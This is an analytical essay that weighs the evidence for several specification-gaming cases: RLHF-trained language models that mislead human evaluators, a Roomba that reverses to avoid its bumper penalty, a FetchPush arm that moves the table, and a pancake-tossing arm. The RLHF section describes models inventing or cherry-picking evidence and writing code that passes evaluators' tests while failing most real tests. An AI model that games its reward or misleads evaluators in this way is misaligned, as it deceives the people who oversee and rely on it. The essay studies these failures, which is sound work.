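These experiments test the mathematics more than they test whether it applies to real training. Real raters do not follow a known formula, and the theorem describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. Emmons says in the AXRP interview that the paper does not analyse how training reaches that policy. The paper's results therefore do not show whether a hand seen hovering partway through training would have kept hovering as training continued.

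### Language models that persuade people of wrong answers

In September 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues published evidence from real people, though it involved text instead of robotics. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* examined whether training on human approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. The researchers did not instruct or train the models to mislead people, because they wanted to know whether misleading people would emerge by itself.

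The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, people judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

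Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
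|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more because they accepted more of the models' mistakes. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

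On the reading questions, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and kept their arguments consistent, while the untrained version sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. On the programming task, the trained models wrote tangled code that passed every test the student thought of. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled the student, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

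Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the evaluators' errors. The student programmers didn't put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the model's programs after it was trained (558 seconds against 540). The result also didn't depend on a few gullible people, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the reward. But with only ten programmers, the statistical evidence for the programming result is borderline (p = 0.049).

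The most useful check was a control run that rewarded the models for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading behavior.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or under 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Like a rater who sees a scene through one camera, the readers judged passages they had only partly read. The size of the effect therefore also depends on the time limit, and Wen and colleagues did not test how it changes with more time or better evaluators.

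The programming result also has a weakness, because no human feedback entered that training run directly. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its results correlated with people's judgements almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), so it is a sensible substitute.

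Earlier researchers had used a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger. The probe identified the flawed programs with near-perfect accuracy. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. They conclude that accidental misleading may differ in kind from the deliberately induced sort. Their result is a reason not to assume that a system that misleads people must contain something that looks like a lie, but it doesn't prove that the model had no internal record of being wrong, because a weak probe would give the same result.

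Both language models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. A more capable model might find the right answer more easily and so gain less from persuasion, or it might be more persuasive.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* covers how deception emerges, how to detect it from a system's behaviour or internal activity, and how to audit for it. It also makes the sweeping claim that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger it. The simulated hand offers little support for that claim. It had an incentive, but what looked like a capability to deceive may have been only an inability to grasp a ball.

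### What the later research adds to the 2017 case

Together, the theory and the experiment with language models make OpenAI's account easier to believe. Lang and colleagues show that a rater's blind spot can make the wrong behaviour optimal, even if the rater reasons sensibly about what is visible. Wen and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour and that it fools real people. It is now harder to suspect that the hand was a freak result of one odd set-up, though that was a reasonable suspicion before 2024.

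Neither group reran the grasping task. Their results make it more probable that raters' mistakes could have produced a hovering hand, but they don't confirm that this happened in the 2017 run.

Wen and colleagues' control run suggests a better test. A simulator can record directly whether the fingers are holding the ball, so a researcher could train one robot on that record and another on human ratings from a single camera, with everything else the same. If the first robot learned to grasp and the second learned to hover, clumsiness would no longer be a plausible explanation. If both hovered, the explanation would be that the robot could not pick up the ball, not that the raters were misled.

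## The Roomba that drove backwards

According to its owner, a Roomba that was rewarded for driving fast and penalized when its bumper registered a collision learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper at the back. The case involves no raters or simulator, but it depends on a blind spot similar to the one in OpenAI's experiment, where raters could not tell from a single camera how far away the simulated hand was. Almost all the evidence is one tweet, so judging the case mostly means working out whether a Roomba could have behaved this way, and under what reward.

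### From a tweet to the list

*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the whole tweet, in which the pseudonymous Custard Smingleigh reports connecting a neural network to "my Roomba". The aim was for the robot to navigate without bumping into things, using "a reward scheme to encourage speed and discourage hitting the bumper sensors". According to the tweet, the robot learned to drive backwards "because there are no bumpers on the back".

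Most descriptions in the list are summaries, but this one is entirely a quotation, so anyone who copies it repeats the author's own account.

The entry is undated, but the tweet's web address contains an identification number that encodes the time of posting. Dividing the number by 2²² gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. This tweet was posted at 00:18 UTC on 8 November 2018 (still 7 November in the Americas). Krakovna had announced the list seven months earlier, so the Roomba was not one of the original entries.

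The list credits a Tumblr blog called Butterfly in the Well. The address of the Tumblr post seems to include the names of two other blogs, which usually means that people have been reposting one another. If so, the story passed through at least three people between the tweet and the list, and perhaps none of them had any contact with the tweet's author or the robot.

The entry links to no video, code or training log, and people who later quoted it on forums did not mention any. If the author ever posted a clip in reply to a question, the list did not include it as of April 2024. The entry also gives no real name, occupation or affiliation for Custard Smingleigh, so we can't judge the claim by the author's record with robots.

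The tweet is structured like a joke, with a sensible plan, a silly result and an explanation as the punchline. It could still be true, since plenty of true stories about learning systems are funny. But someone telling a funny story in three sentences would have little reason to mention it if the robot had reversed in only two runs out of five, or had spent the first hour going in circles.

The author's most important omission is whether the reversing robot hit anything. The explanation about bumpers implies that it did, and that nothing registered the collisions. But if the robot avoided the furniture while reversing, it did what its owner wanted in an odd-looking way, and the case would not be specification gaming.

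### Does it count as a real-world case?

Around 2023, someone collecting evidence about AI risk asked users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, for the strongest real-world examples of several kinds of failure, including specification gaming. They said existing collections consisted almost entirely of demonstrations and toy environments, with few deployed systems. One person replied with the Roomba quotation from Krakovna's list and added, "I guess this counts as real-world?"

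The Roomba is a real-world example in one sense. The robot was a physical machine, so if the story is true, the learning system exploited a gap in real hardware rather than a bug in simulated physics. But the owner had replaced the factory software with an experiment, so this was not a product failing in a customer's home, and only the owner's household was likely to suffer from the result. By the asker's standard, which was about systems in actual use, the Roomba is closer to a demonstration.

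The same answer listed two incidents in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot argued with or threatened a user. On LessWrong's copy of the thread, a reader objected that these were not clearly specification gaming, because nobody outside the company knew how Microsoft had trained or rewarded the model. The Roomba example is less open to this objection because its owner names both parts of the reward, although he doesn't say how large the penalty was or how the program measured speed. Whether driving backwards was worthwhile depends on those two details, as the arithmetic below shows.

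Another commenter predicted that people would find simple demonstrations almost as convincing as real-world cases, and suggested putting together 20 good videos. The Roomba would be an obvious choice if anyone had a video of it.

### Two cleaning robots that nobody built

The Roomba is easy to confuse with an older, hypothetical example. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on inferring what a designer wanted from the reward they wrote down, mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The paper credits the example to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used AI textbook. The paper came out a year before the tweet, so it cannot be referring to Custard Smingleigh's robot.

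The wording makes the confusion worse. The paper says that reward hacking "happens when" a vacuum cleaner does this, and the same sentence also mentions a racing boat that circled to collect points in a video game. A reader can't tell from the sentence that the boat did this in an experiment at OpenAI, while the vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment.

The two vacuum cleaners also fail for different reasons. Suppose a room contains 20 grams of dust and one robot earns 1 point per gram it picks up. Cleaning the room once earns 20 points. If the robot then empties its bin onto the floor and cleans again, it has 40, and it can repeat this until its battery runs down. Its dust sensor works perfectly, but the score never subtracts the dust it dumps. The Roomba's flaw is in its sensing, so its collisions never change its score.

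*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways AI systems might cause accidents, contains a closer parallel to the Roomba. It describes a cleaning robot, also hypothetical, that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and so closes its eyes. According to the survey, designers rarely have a perfect measure of how well a task has gone, so they reward a partial measure based on what the robot can sense.

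A Roomba with a bumper only at the front fits that explanation well. Driving backwards keeps the sensor from detecting collisions, so the robot doesn't have to switch it off. The survey also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex. That may be true, but the Roomba would show that it can also happen with a simple robot in a simple environment.

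This close fit probably helped the story spread by giving people who had been using an imaginary cleaning robot a real one to cite. It is also a reason for some caution, because anyone who knew the imaginary version could easily have invented the tweet.

### Why a Roomba has no bumper at the back

The tweet's claim about the hardware is correct for ordinary Roombas. *Roomba robot vacuum cleaners*, a guide by the science writer Chris Woodford on the website Explain that Stuff, describes a plastic front bumper with a built-in touch sensor. Above the bumper, an infrared sensor detects walls and obstacles ahead so that the robot can slow down before reaching them. Infrared "cliff" sensors on the underside point at the floor and detect stairs. A simplified drawing from one of the maker's patents also shows the obstacle bumper at the front and the dust bin at the back.

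The engineering firm Fictiv took a Roomba apart and found a large sheet-metal spring that pushes the front bumper back out after a collision. The robot also had four cliff detectors and an optical encoder, which registered the direction of travel by reading a moving pattern. So at least that model had the information needed to tell forward from backward.

One of the Roomba's designers explains the factory software in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*. At a minimum, the robot needs two behaviours, which he calls Cruise and Escape. Cruise constantly drives the motors forward, regardless of sensor readings. Escape monitors two switches on the front bumper and takes over when a collision closes one or both of them. If only the left switch closes, the obstacle is on the left.

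A rear bumper would add little with that software, because Cruise only drives forward and the robot nearly always hits obstacles with its front. But the wheels turn equally well in both directions, so if a neural network replaces Cruise and Escape, a front bumper may no longer be enough. If the tweet is true, its author used a sensor suited to the old program to reward the new one.

### Driving a Roomba from a neural network

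The Roomba's maker, iRobot (2015), published a specification for the serial interface of the Create 2, a robot for hobbyists and students that shares its design with the Roomba 600 series. A computer plugged into a socket at the right rear of the robot can control the motors and read the sensors. The tweet does not identify the model, so the details may have differed, but earlier Roombas had a similar interface.

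The main driving command takes a speed and a turning radius. Speeds run from −500 to 500 millimetres per second, and a negative speed makes the robot go backwards. A second command sets the speed of each wheel separately over the same range, so both commands allow the same top speed backwards as forwards.

The interface has two modes in which a program can control the motors:

- In Safe mode, the robot stops all its motors if a wheel drops, if someone plugs in the charger, or if it detects a cliff while driving forward. It also stops for a cliff while reversing, but only in a tight turn, with a radius smaller than the robot's own.
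- In Full mode, none of these conditions stops it.

Bumps are not on the list in either mode, so a program can drive the robot into a wall and keep its wheels turning. Whether the bump has any consequence depends on the program. The tweet's account depends on this, because a built-in stop after every bump would have affected the training as well as the reward.

Because of the exception for reversing, a robot that backs straight towards a staircase in Safe mode will not stop when its cliff sensors detect the edge. It stops once a wheel drops, when part of the robot is already over the step. A reward based on speed and bumps does not discourage this, so presumably the robot could not reach any stairs or the owner was ready to catch it.

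Adams used a neural network to control a Roomba long before 2018, in a PhD project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he describes in *RoombaNet* (2006). He mounted a computer about the size of a stick of gum on top of the robot, with a wireless card and a custom circuit board that let the computer share the robot's battery. The parts cost about $250.

Adams's program loaded an evolved neural network from a file, backed the Roomba off its charging dock, let the network drive for a few minutes and then returned to the dock. It sent about 33 commands a second. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would travel 9 millimetres between commands, which is close enough control to avoid furniture. Adams does not mention a preference for driving backwards. He also doesn't say where the network evolved, so his robot shows that a network can drive a Roomba, but not that it can learn to do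 so while driving.

Learning on the robot itself would have been slow but not hopeless. Neither control mode allows the battery to charge, and Explain that Stuff puts the running time of a new Roomba at one to two hours. At Adams's rate, the robot would receive about 120,000 commands in an hour. If it bumped into something every ten seconds, it would have 360 bumps in that time. That is very little experience for learning to steer around a living room, but it could easily be enough to learn that bumps are rarer in one direction than in the other.

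The hardware, then, gives no reason to doubt the tweet. A hobbyist with some skill could have built everything in it.

### When driving backwards earns more

The reward is harder to assess because the author gives no numbers, but a simple version can illustrate it. Suppose the robot's reward each second is its speed in metres per second, minus 1 for every bump the sensor registers. Its total reward for a run is then the number of metres driven minus the number of registered bumps.

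If the Roomba drives forward at 0.3 metres per second and hits something every ten seconds, it earns 3 points for the 3 metres it covers in that time and loses 1 for the bump. That leaves 2 points, or 0.2 per second. In reverse at the same speed, it loses no points for bumps, so it earns 0.3 per second as long as it keeps moving or the program registers it as moving.

That proviso matters because a robot that backs into a wall may stay there, since without a bumper signal its network has no obvious cue to turn away. If the reward depends on real movement and the robot is stuck for a fraction f of the time, the reward for reversing is 0.3 × (1 − f), which exceeds 0.2 only if f is below one third.

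If the robot also meets something after every ten seconds of driving in reverse, and then needs s seconds to get free, it is stuck for s seconds out of every 10 + s. So f stays below one third when s is less than 5. This seems achievable, because a round robot that pushes against a wall at an angle tends to slide along it, and a network that already varies its steering will often turn away by accident. A chair with its legs close together could hold the robot for much longer, though.

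If the robot loses c points per bump and drives d metres between bumps, reversing scores higher than driving forward when f is below c/d, regardless of the robot's speed.

| Penalty per bump | Metres between bumps, driving forward | Reversing wins if the robot is stuck for less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10% of the time |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7% of the time |
| 3 | 3 | 100% of the time |

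In the last row, driving forward earns nothing overall, so any movement in reverse is an improvement. An owner keen to protect the furniture might well have chosen a heavy penalty like this one, which would have made driving backwards more attractive. The table also slightly understates the benefit of reversing, because it ignores the time a forward-driving robot loses getting away from obstacles.

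The second row shows a weakness in the story. As a robot gets better at driving forward, it bumps into things less often and has less to gain from reversing. A robot that drives forward without ever bumping into anything earns the full 0.3, which is more than a reversing robot earns if it ever gets stuck. The front obstacle sensor might have let the robot learn to avoid collisions, but only if the owner fed its readings to the network. If the network received only the bumper signal, it could not have anticipated a collision, and reversing may have been the best policy available.

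Even with good sensors, the robot could have settled on reversing before it learned to steer. Early in training it steers badly, so it often hits things when it drives forward. It can stop losing points just by reversing its wheels, whereas avoiding obstacles takes practice, and it gets little of that practice once it starts driving backwards.

### What the program may have counted as speed

Everything so far assumes that the reward counts speed in either direction, but iRobot represents backward motion with a negative number. If the programmer had simply added the robot's speed setting to the reward, a reversing robot would have received −0.3 per second and learned to avoid reversing. For the tweet to be true, the program must have ignored the minus sign or measured speed without a sign.

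The driving command treats turning on the spot as a special value of the radius, and the speed setting stays the same. A robot spinning in place at a setting of 300 millimetres per second therefore appears to be moving at 0.3 metres per second, and it will hardly ever bump into anything. If the program took speed from the commands, the robot could have earned the maximum reward by spinning in place.

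The sample sensor reading in *roomba*, a package for controlling the robot from the programming language Racket, shows that a hobbyist could have used either the motion requested of the robot or the motion it made. The reading includes the requested speed, radius and wheel speeds, and separately the distance and angle the robot has covered. The table compares the options, using the same invented numbers as before.

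| What counts as speed | Forward, with bumps | Backward | Spinning on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed setting, with its sign | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Speed setting, sign ignored | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance according to the wheels, sign ignored | 0.2 | 0.3 if the wheels slip when the robot is stuck | 0 |
| Real movement across the floor, sign ignored | 0.2 | 0.3 × (1 − f) | 0 |

The third row fits the tweet best. When the robot spins, its wheels turn in opposite directions, so their motion averages zero and spinning earns no reward. When it backs into a wall and its wheels slip, they still record a distance, so the robot loses no reward by being stuck. Reversing then clearly scores highest. If the wheels stall instead of slipping, the fourth row applies.

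The owner may have avoided the spinning problem in another way, such as by letting the network choose only among a few movements. But the table shows that "encourage speed" does not fully describe a reward. Of four reasonable ways to program such a reward, one rules out the reported behaviour, one makes it no better than spinning, and two make it, or could make it, the best option. I think this makes the tweet plausible, but it is far from confirming it.

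### Two better-documented robots

Reversing also appears in the list's entry for a line-following robot, which is supported by a paper. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) trained a robot built from a Lego kit with a small programmable computer. The learning took place on the robot itself and used Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, then corrects the estimate based on what the robot does next.

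According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. It learned to go backwards along a straight section by alternately turning left and right, instead of following the track forward around a curve.

This trick is neater than the Roomba's because the robot had no reverse action. The entry does not explain the mechanics, but they presumably depended on how the robot turned. Suppose it turned left by running only its left wheel backwards, and right by running only its right wheel backwards. After one turn each way, both wheels would have gone back by the same amount, leaving the robot facing its original direction but a little further back. If it had turned by spinning on the spot, with its wheels running in opposite directions at equal speed, alternating the turns would not have moved it.

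This case has a much stronger source than a tweet, because the list credits Vamplew, who ran the experiment, with passing it on. He presented the paper at a conference in Hobart in November 2004. In the abstract, he names the algorithm and says that he applied it to two tasks with differing results, which he goes on to explain. He does not mention the reversing there, so a writer who wants to cite it would need to find the passage in the paper.

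Vamplew's Lego robot makes it easier to believe that a cheap physical robot, learning on its own hardware, will go backwards if its reward ignores direction. But it reversed because the straight section was easier than the curve, so it does not support the explanation about the Roomba's bumpers.

*Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) describes evolving a neural network to drive a Khepera, a small round research robot with eight sensors and two motors. The whole process ran on the physical robot, without human intervention. Unlike the Roomba, the Khepera reportedly settled on driving with the side that had better sensor coverage in front, though this detail is worth checking in the paper before citing it.

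If the report is right, the Khepera looks like a counterexample to the Roomba, since a robot penalized for sensing obstacles should lead with its blind side. The arithmetic above suggests why it might lead with its sensors instead. The Khepera's infrared sensors detect an obstacle before the robot touches it, so a network can learn to turn away in time. Leading with the sensors then brings very little penalty, while leading with the blind side still gets the robot stuck. A Roomba's bumper registers an obstacle only after the robot has hit it, so turning away in time is much harder to learn from the bumper alone.

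The comparison also suggests that the network might have ended up driving forward, as the Roomba's owner intended, if it had also received readings from the front obstacle sensor and had enough time.

### How to run it again

This is probably one of the cheapest to repeat of the robot cases that lack a paper. It needs a used Roomba with a serial socket, a small computer and a room with some furniture. The tweet doesn't specify the network's inputs, its actions, the size of the penalty or the measure of speed, so the experimenter would have to choose them, but the third row of the speed table would be a sensible place to start.

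The most informative change would be to add a rear bumper with the same penalty for pressing it. If the robot reverses without the rear bumper but not with it, the author's explanation is very likely correct. If it reverses either way, the cause must be something else, such as a motor connection that swaps forward and backward, or a network that happened to favour reverse before training began.

One run of each version would not be enough, because a robot that chose between forwards and backwards at random would drive backwards about half the time. Five out of five such robots would do so only about 3% of the time. The experimenter should also film the floor behind the robot and count the collisions there, since a preference for reverse is specification gaming only if the robot still hits things.

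## The robot arm that moved the table

The Roomba's owner left out nearly everything another person would need to repeat the experiment, but the list's block-moving entry at least gives the exact software, FetchPush-v0. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it "achieves the goal by moving the table itself". The original source is a bug report that someone called Chopra filed in 2018 in the code repository of OpenAI Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning.

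Gym's users report bugs as "issues", which are public threads on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can open one, and other users or the maintainers can reply. Chopra's issue is number 920. The list credits Matthew Rahtz with passing it on.

The entry's one-sentence summary omits how often the arm moved the table, whether anyone else saw it happen, and how the maintainers responded. A writer who wants to cite the case should look for these details in the thread, because everything below about what the arm did comes from the summary, which is a retelling. The task is public, though, so readers can work out whether moving the table would have earned reward.

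### The pushing task

OpenAI launched Gym in 2016. The Register's *Wanna build an AI robot?* (2018) covered the release of the robotics tasks on 26 February 2018. The bug report probably followed soon afterwards, since a January 2018 note in OpenAI's Gym change log already refers to item number 834.

FetchPush was one of eight tasks in the release. The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that took over the software, describes the task in its current documentation, *Push*. The robot is a simulated Fetch, a research robot with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. The gripper stays closed, so the arm can't pick up the block and has to push it.

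At the start of each attempt, the program places the block and the target at random within 15 centimetres of the gripper's position in each horizontal direction, with the block at least 10 centimetres from the gripper. The arm then makes 50 small movements over two seconds. After each movement, it receives a reward of 0 if the centre of the block is within 5 centimetres of the target, and −1 otherwise. An arm that never gets the block that close scores −50, while one that does so after one second and leaves the block in place scores about −25.

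This reward is sparse, so it gives the arm no signal about whether the block is getting closer to the target. In *Ingredients for robotics research*, the OpenAI post that announced the tasks, Plappert, Andrychowicz and their co-authors argue that sparse rewards are more realistic for robotics and encourage people to use them. The tasks also have a dense version, in which the reward is minus the distance between the block and the target. Moving the table would increase the reward in either version.

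These details describe the current versions of the task, and some may have differed in version 0. The sparse reward was there from the beginning, since OpenAI's post describes the same values of −1 and 0.

### Learning from failed attempts

A sparse reward makes learning difficult because an arm that moves at random will rarely push the block to the target. Nearly every attempt earns −50, which gives an ordinary algorithm almost nothing to learn from.

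Hindsight experience replay, the method in the list's summary, gets around this by changing the goal after the attempt. OpenAI explains it with a related task, in which the arm has to slide a puck to a target by hitting it. If the target is 30 centimetres away and the puck stops after 20, the attempt fails, but the same movements would have succeeded with a target at 20 centimetres. The algorithm stores the attempt a second time with that spot as the goal, recalculates the reward, and learns from it how to send a puck 20 centimetres. After many such attempts, it learns to reach whatever target it is given, including the original one.

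To make this possible, the software reports two positions at every step: the goal the arm is meant to achieve and the one it has achieved so far. In FetchPush, the second is the block's current position, and the method does not depend on how the block got there.

OpenAI published the tasks and code for the method, so Chopra may have run the method on the tasks without writing any part of the reward. If so, the case differs from that of the Roomba, whose owner wrote the reward.

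### Why moving the table would pay

The list's summary describes a target position "on a table", but the software measures both the block and the target in global coordinates, meaning their positions in the simulated room. This difference matters only if the table can move, because the arm can then bring the block to the target by moving either the block across the table or the table itself.

Let b be the block's starting position in the room and g the position of the target. Let t be how far the table moves, and s how far the block slides across the tabletop. All four are vectors, so they have a direction as well as a length. The arm earns the higher reward when

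|b + t + s − g| < 5 cm

The designers wanted the arm to push the block, making s equal to g − b. But if the table moves by g − b and the block rides along, the result is the same. If the target had been a mark on the tabletop, it would have moved too, and t would have dropped out of the formula:

|b + s − g| < 5 cm

The difference shows up with a block that starts 15 centimetres from its target.

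| What happens | Distance to the target in the room | Distance to a mark on the tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pushes the block 15 cm and the table stays still | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| The arm moves the table 15 cm and the block rides along | 0 cm | 15 cm |
| The arm pushes the block 15 cm across the tabletop, but the table slips back 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |

The last row shows that if the table is loose, scoring in room coordinates can also penalize an arm for doing what the designers wanted.

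The block would probably move with the table without sliding. Moving the table 15 centimetres in one second takes an acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared, if it speeds up for the first half of that time and slows down for the rest. A friction coefficient above about 0.06, roughly that of ice, is enough to keep the block in place on the table, and ordinary surfaces have more friction than that.

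Moving the table may even be easier than pushing the block. To push a block to the right, the gripper first has to get round to its left side, and a slightly off-centre push sends the block off at an angle. An arm that can drag the whole tabletop can press down almost anywhere and move in the direction from the block to the target. The policy can work out that direction because it receives the positions of the gripper and the block, along with the goal. It doesn't receive the table's position, but it doesn't need it.

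Hindsight experience replay could have helped the arm discover the trick. With a fixed table, the block stays put when the gripper misses it, so the algorithm learns very little from an early miss. With a loose table, a gripper that misses the block might bump the table and still shift the block by a few centimetres. The method would then record the attempt as a successful way of moving the block. But this would only have sped up the discovery, because the reward favours the trick under any learning algorithm.

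### Could the table move?

The task runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which builds each scene from a model file listing every object and the joints that allow it to move. An object without a joint is fixed to whatever it is attached to. So if Chopra's arm did move the table, either the model file for version 0 gave the table a joint or Chopra had changed the file.

Farama's version history does not settle which. It starts at version 1 and does not mention the table:

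- Version 1 uses mujoco_py, an interface to the simulator that nobody maintains any more.
- Version 2 switches to a newer interface from MuJoCo's own developers.
- Version 3 fixes a fault that stopped the simulation from resetting properly between attempts.
- Version 4 fixes a mismatch between the starting position and the documentation.

Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* describe no changes between the release of 1 February 2018, which came just before the robotics tasks, and that of August 2021. OpenAI's own log, which covers part of this gap, records the addition of the robotics tasks and "lots of bugfixes" a year later, but no change to the Fetch tasks.

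The version number is a clue. In January 2018, OpenAI raised the version numbers of its older MuJoCo tasks because an update to the simulator was likely to change their results slightly. It presumably had a similar reason for replacing FetchPush-v0 with FetchPush-v1. Fixing a loose table would be a very good reason, and I'd guess that is what happened. Comparing the model files would confirm this or rule it out in a few minutes, because they show whether the table has a joint in each version.

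### Exploit or defect?

If version 0 did have a loose table, the case was probably both a learned exploit and a defect in the simulation. The defect would be in the model of the table, not in the simulated physics, because a real light table also moves when shoved and carries along whatever is on top. The list's sliding walker, by contrast, pushed one leg through the other, which real legs cannot do.

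Two features of the simulation would have made the table easier to move than a real one. The robot's base is fixed in place, so it doesn't roll backwards when the arm pushes. The documentation also labels the part that each action moves "mocap". In MuJoCo, this usually means that the program moves an invisible handle and the simulator pulls the gripper after it, instead of driving motors at the arm's joints. An arm moved this way can push much harder than a real Fetch's motors would allow.

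OpenAI had used these environments to train models for physical robots. A policy that depended on moving the table would be useless in a laboratory with a workbench too heavy to move, however well it scored in simulation.

Farama's documentation describes the task as moving the block "by pushing with its gripper", and the designers wanted to test whether an algorithm could learn to do that. By this standard, moving the table counts as specification gaming, though it is a milder case than a robot that achieves nothing at all. One could also argue that the arm did nothing wrong, because the reward depends on the block's position and the block ended up in the right place. If a person wanted the block within reach of someone sitting in a particular chair, moving the table would be a good solution.

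The arm may instead have dragged the table by accident, by pressing too hard while learning to push the block. To rule this out, someone could train the arm with a loose table, then fix the table in place and test the same policy without further training. The success rate would fall sharply if the arm had learned to rely on moving the table, but if the movement was accidental, the arm would still get the block to the target fairly often, perhaps more often than before.

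Such a test needs a baseline, because the rules for placing the block and the target start them within 5 centimetres of each other about 7% of the time. A policy that did nothing would succeed in those attempts, so a single success would be weak evidence that the arm had learned anything.

### Running the original version

Running FetchPush-v0 today would take some work. The robotics tasks moved from Gym to their own package in February 2022, and the current documentation does not list version 0. The code from early 2018 should be recoverable from the history of Gym's repository, but it expects old versions of the software it depends on. In 2019, OpenAI's instructions still listed Python 2.7 and 3.5 as the supported versions, and users had to set up MuJoCo separately because it was proprietary.

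The package's maintainers have made part of this easier by providing optional add-ons that install the old interface, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics*. These should help with version 1, but they don't bring back version 0.

It would be simpler to take a current version and give the table a joint. This would show whether an arm with this reward learns to move a loose table, though not what Chopra saw. The experimenter should try several values for the table's weight and its friction with the floor, since an arm can hardly avoid moving a table that slides at a touch and may never learn that a very heavy one moves. In a second run, the experimenter could measure the target's position relative to the tabletop instead of the room. If the arm moved the table in the first run and pushed the block in the second, room coordinates would be the cause.

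### Bug reports as evidence

A bug report is more likely than a tweet to name the version and describe the set-up, because the person who files it usually wants the problem fixed, and the maintainers can't fix it unless they can reproduce it. The fourth of the five questions is whether someone can run the case again. For that, the name "FetchPush-v0" is more useful than a long description of an arm and a table, because it identifies the robot, the physics and the reward.

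Replies to a report can provide a second check on it. In another Gym thread, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that the contact forces recorded for a simulated body had dropped to zero in MuJoCo 2.0. One participant pointed out that this changed the reward in both affected tasks. Someone then suggested in a reply which earlier code change might be responsible and asked the others to test this. If the thread with Chopra's report contains similar information about who else had the problem, which software they used and what might have caused it, the list's summary leaves it out.

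Bug reports can also be unreliable. Users sometimes report faults they introduced themselves, for example by editing a file or installing the wrong software version. Maintainers close issues for many reasons, including lack of time, so a closed issue is not necessarily a confirmed bug.

A successful report can also make a fault harder to confirm, because once the maintainers fix it, anyone who installs the latest version won't see it. Someone could train an arm on FetchPush-v4, watch it push the block across a table that never moves, and conclude that Chopra was mistaken, even though the test wouldn't show how version 0 behaved. Anyone who retells the case should therefore include the version number, which the list gives in the field for the original source but not in its summary.

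## The pancake-tossing robot and other hobby videos

Unlike Chopra's report, which named an exact software version but had no clip, the pancake entry has both a clip and a first-hand account. The two descriptions of the case disagree about which behaviour the reward favoured. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated robot that was supposed to make pancakes learned to throw them "as high in the air as possible" to keep them off the ground for longer. But the developer wrote that the robot would have scored more by keeping the pancake in the pan. If so, the reward favoured what the developer wanted, and the robot failed to learn it.

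### The developer's account

A hobbyist wrote the account, though the list gives the author as "Unity, 2018". Unity only made the software and ran the website. The developer writes in the first person and gives a "complete lack of cooking ability" as the reason for the project. A copy of the account is on another Unity site.

The pancake-tossing robot was probably an entry in a competition that Unity started in December 2017 for users of ML-Agents, its toolkit for training characters and machines in simulated scenes. Unity's *Introducing the winners of the first ML-Agents Challenge* lists a pancake project among the winners, which the company's machine-learning team chose by vote.

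The first version of the arm had three jointed limbs, all subject to gravity, and the learning system controlled the torque at each joint. The arm earned a small reward for every frame of the simulation, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The developer expected the arm to keep the pancake in the pan as long as possible. Instead, the arm tried to throw the pancake "as far as it possibly could" to keep it in the air as long as possible.

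The list changes "far" to "high" and leaves out the developer's next point, that keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more points in total but the arm seemed to have got stuck in a "local minimum". A local minimum is a solution that beats all the similar ones a learner tries, although a very different one would be better.

### Why holding the pancake pays more

The developer is right about the points. Suppose the pancake leaves the pan at height h with upward speed u. Ignoring air resistance, it lands after

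T = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The table assumes a pan 1 metre above the floor. It also assumes a session limit of 20 seconds, which is an invented figure. There must have been some limit, since the developer mentions a later version that held the pancake until the end of the session.

| What the arm does | Time before the session ends |
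|---|---|
| Lets the pancake slide off the pan | 0.5 s |
| Throws it at 5 m/s, at 45 degrees | 0.9 s |
| Throws it at 5 m/s, straight up | 1.2 s |
| Throws it at 10 m/s, at 45 degrees | 1.6 s |
| Throws it at 10 m/s, straight up | 2.1 s |
| Keeps it in the pan | 20 s |

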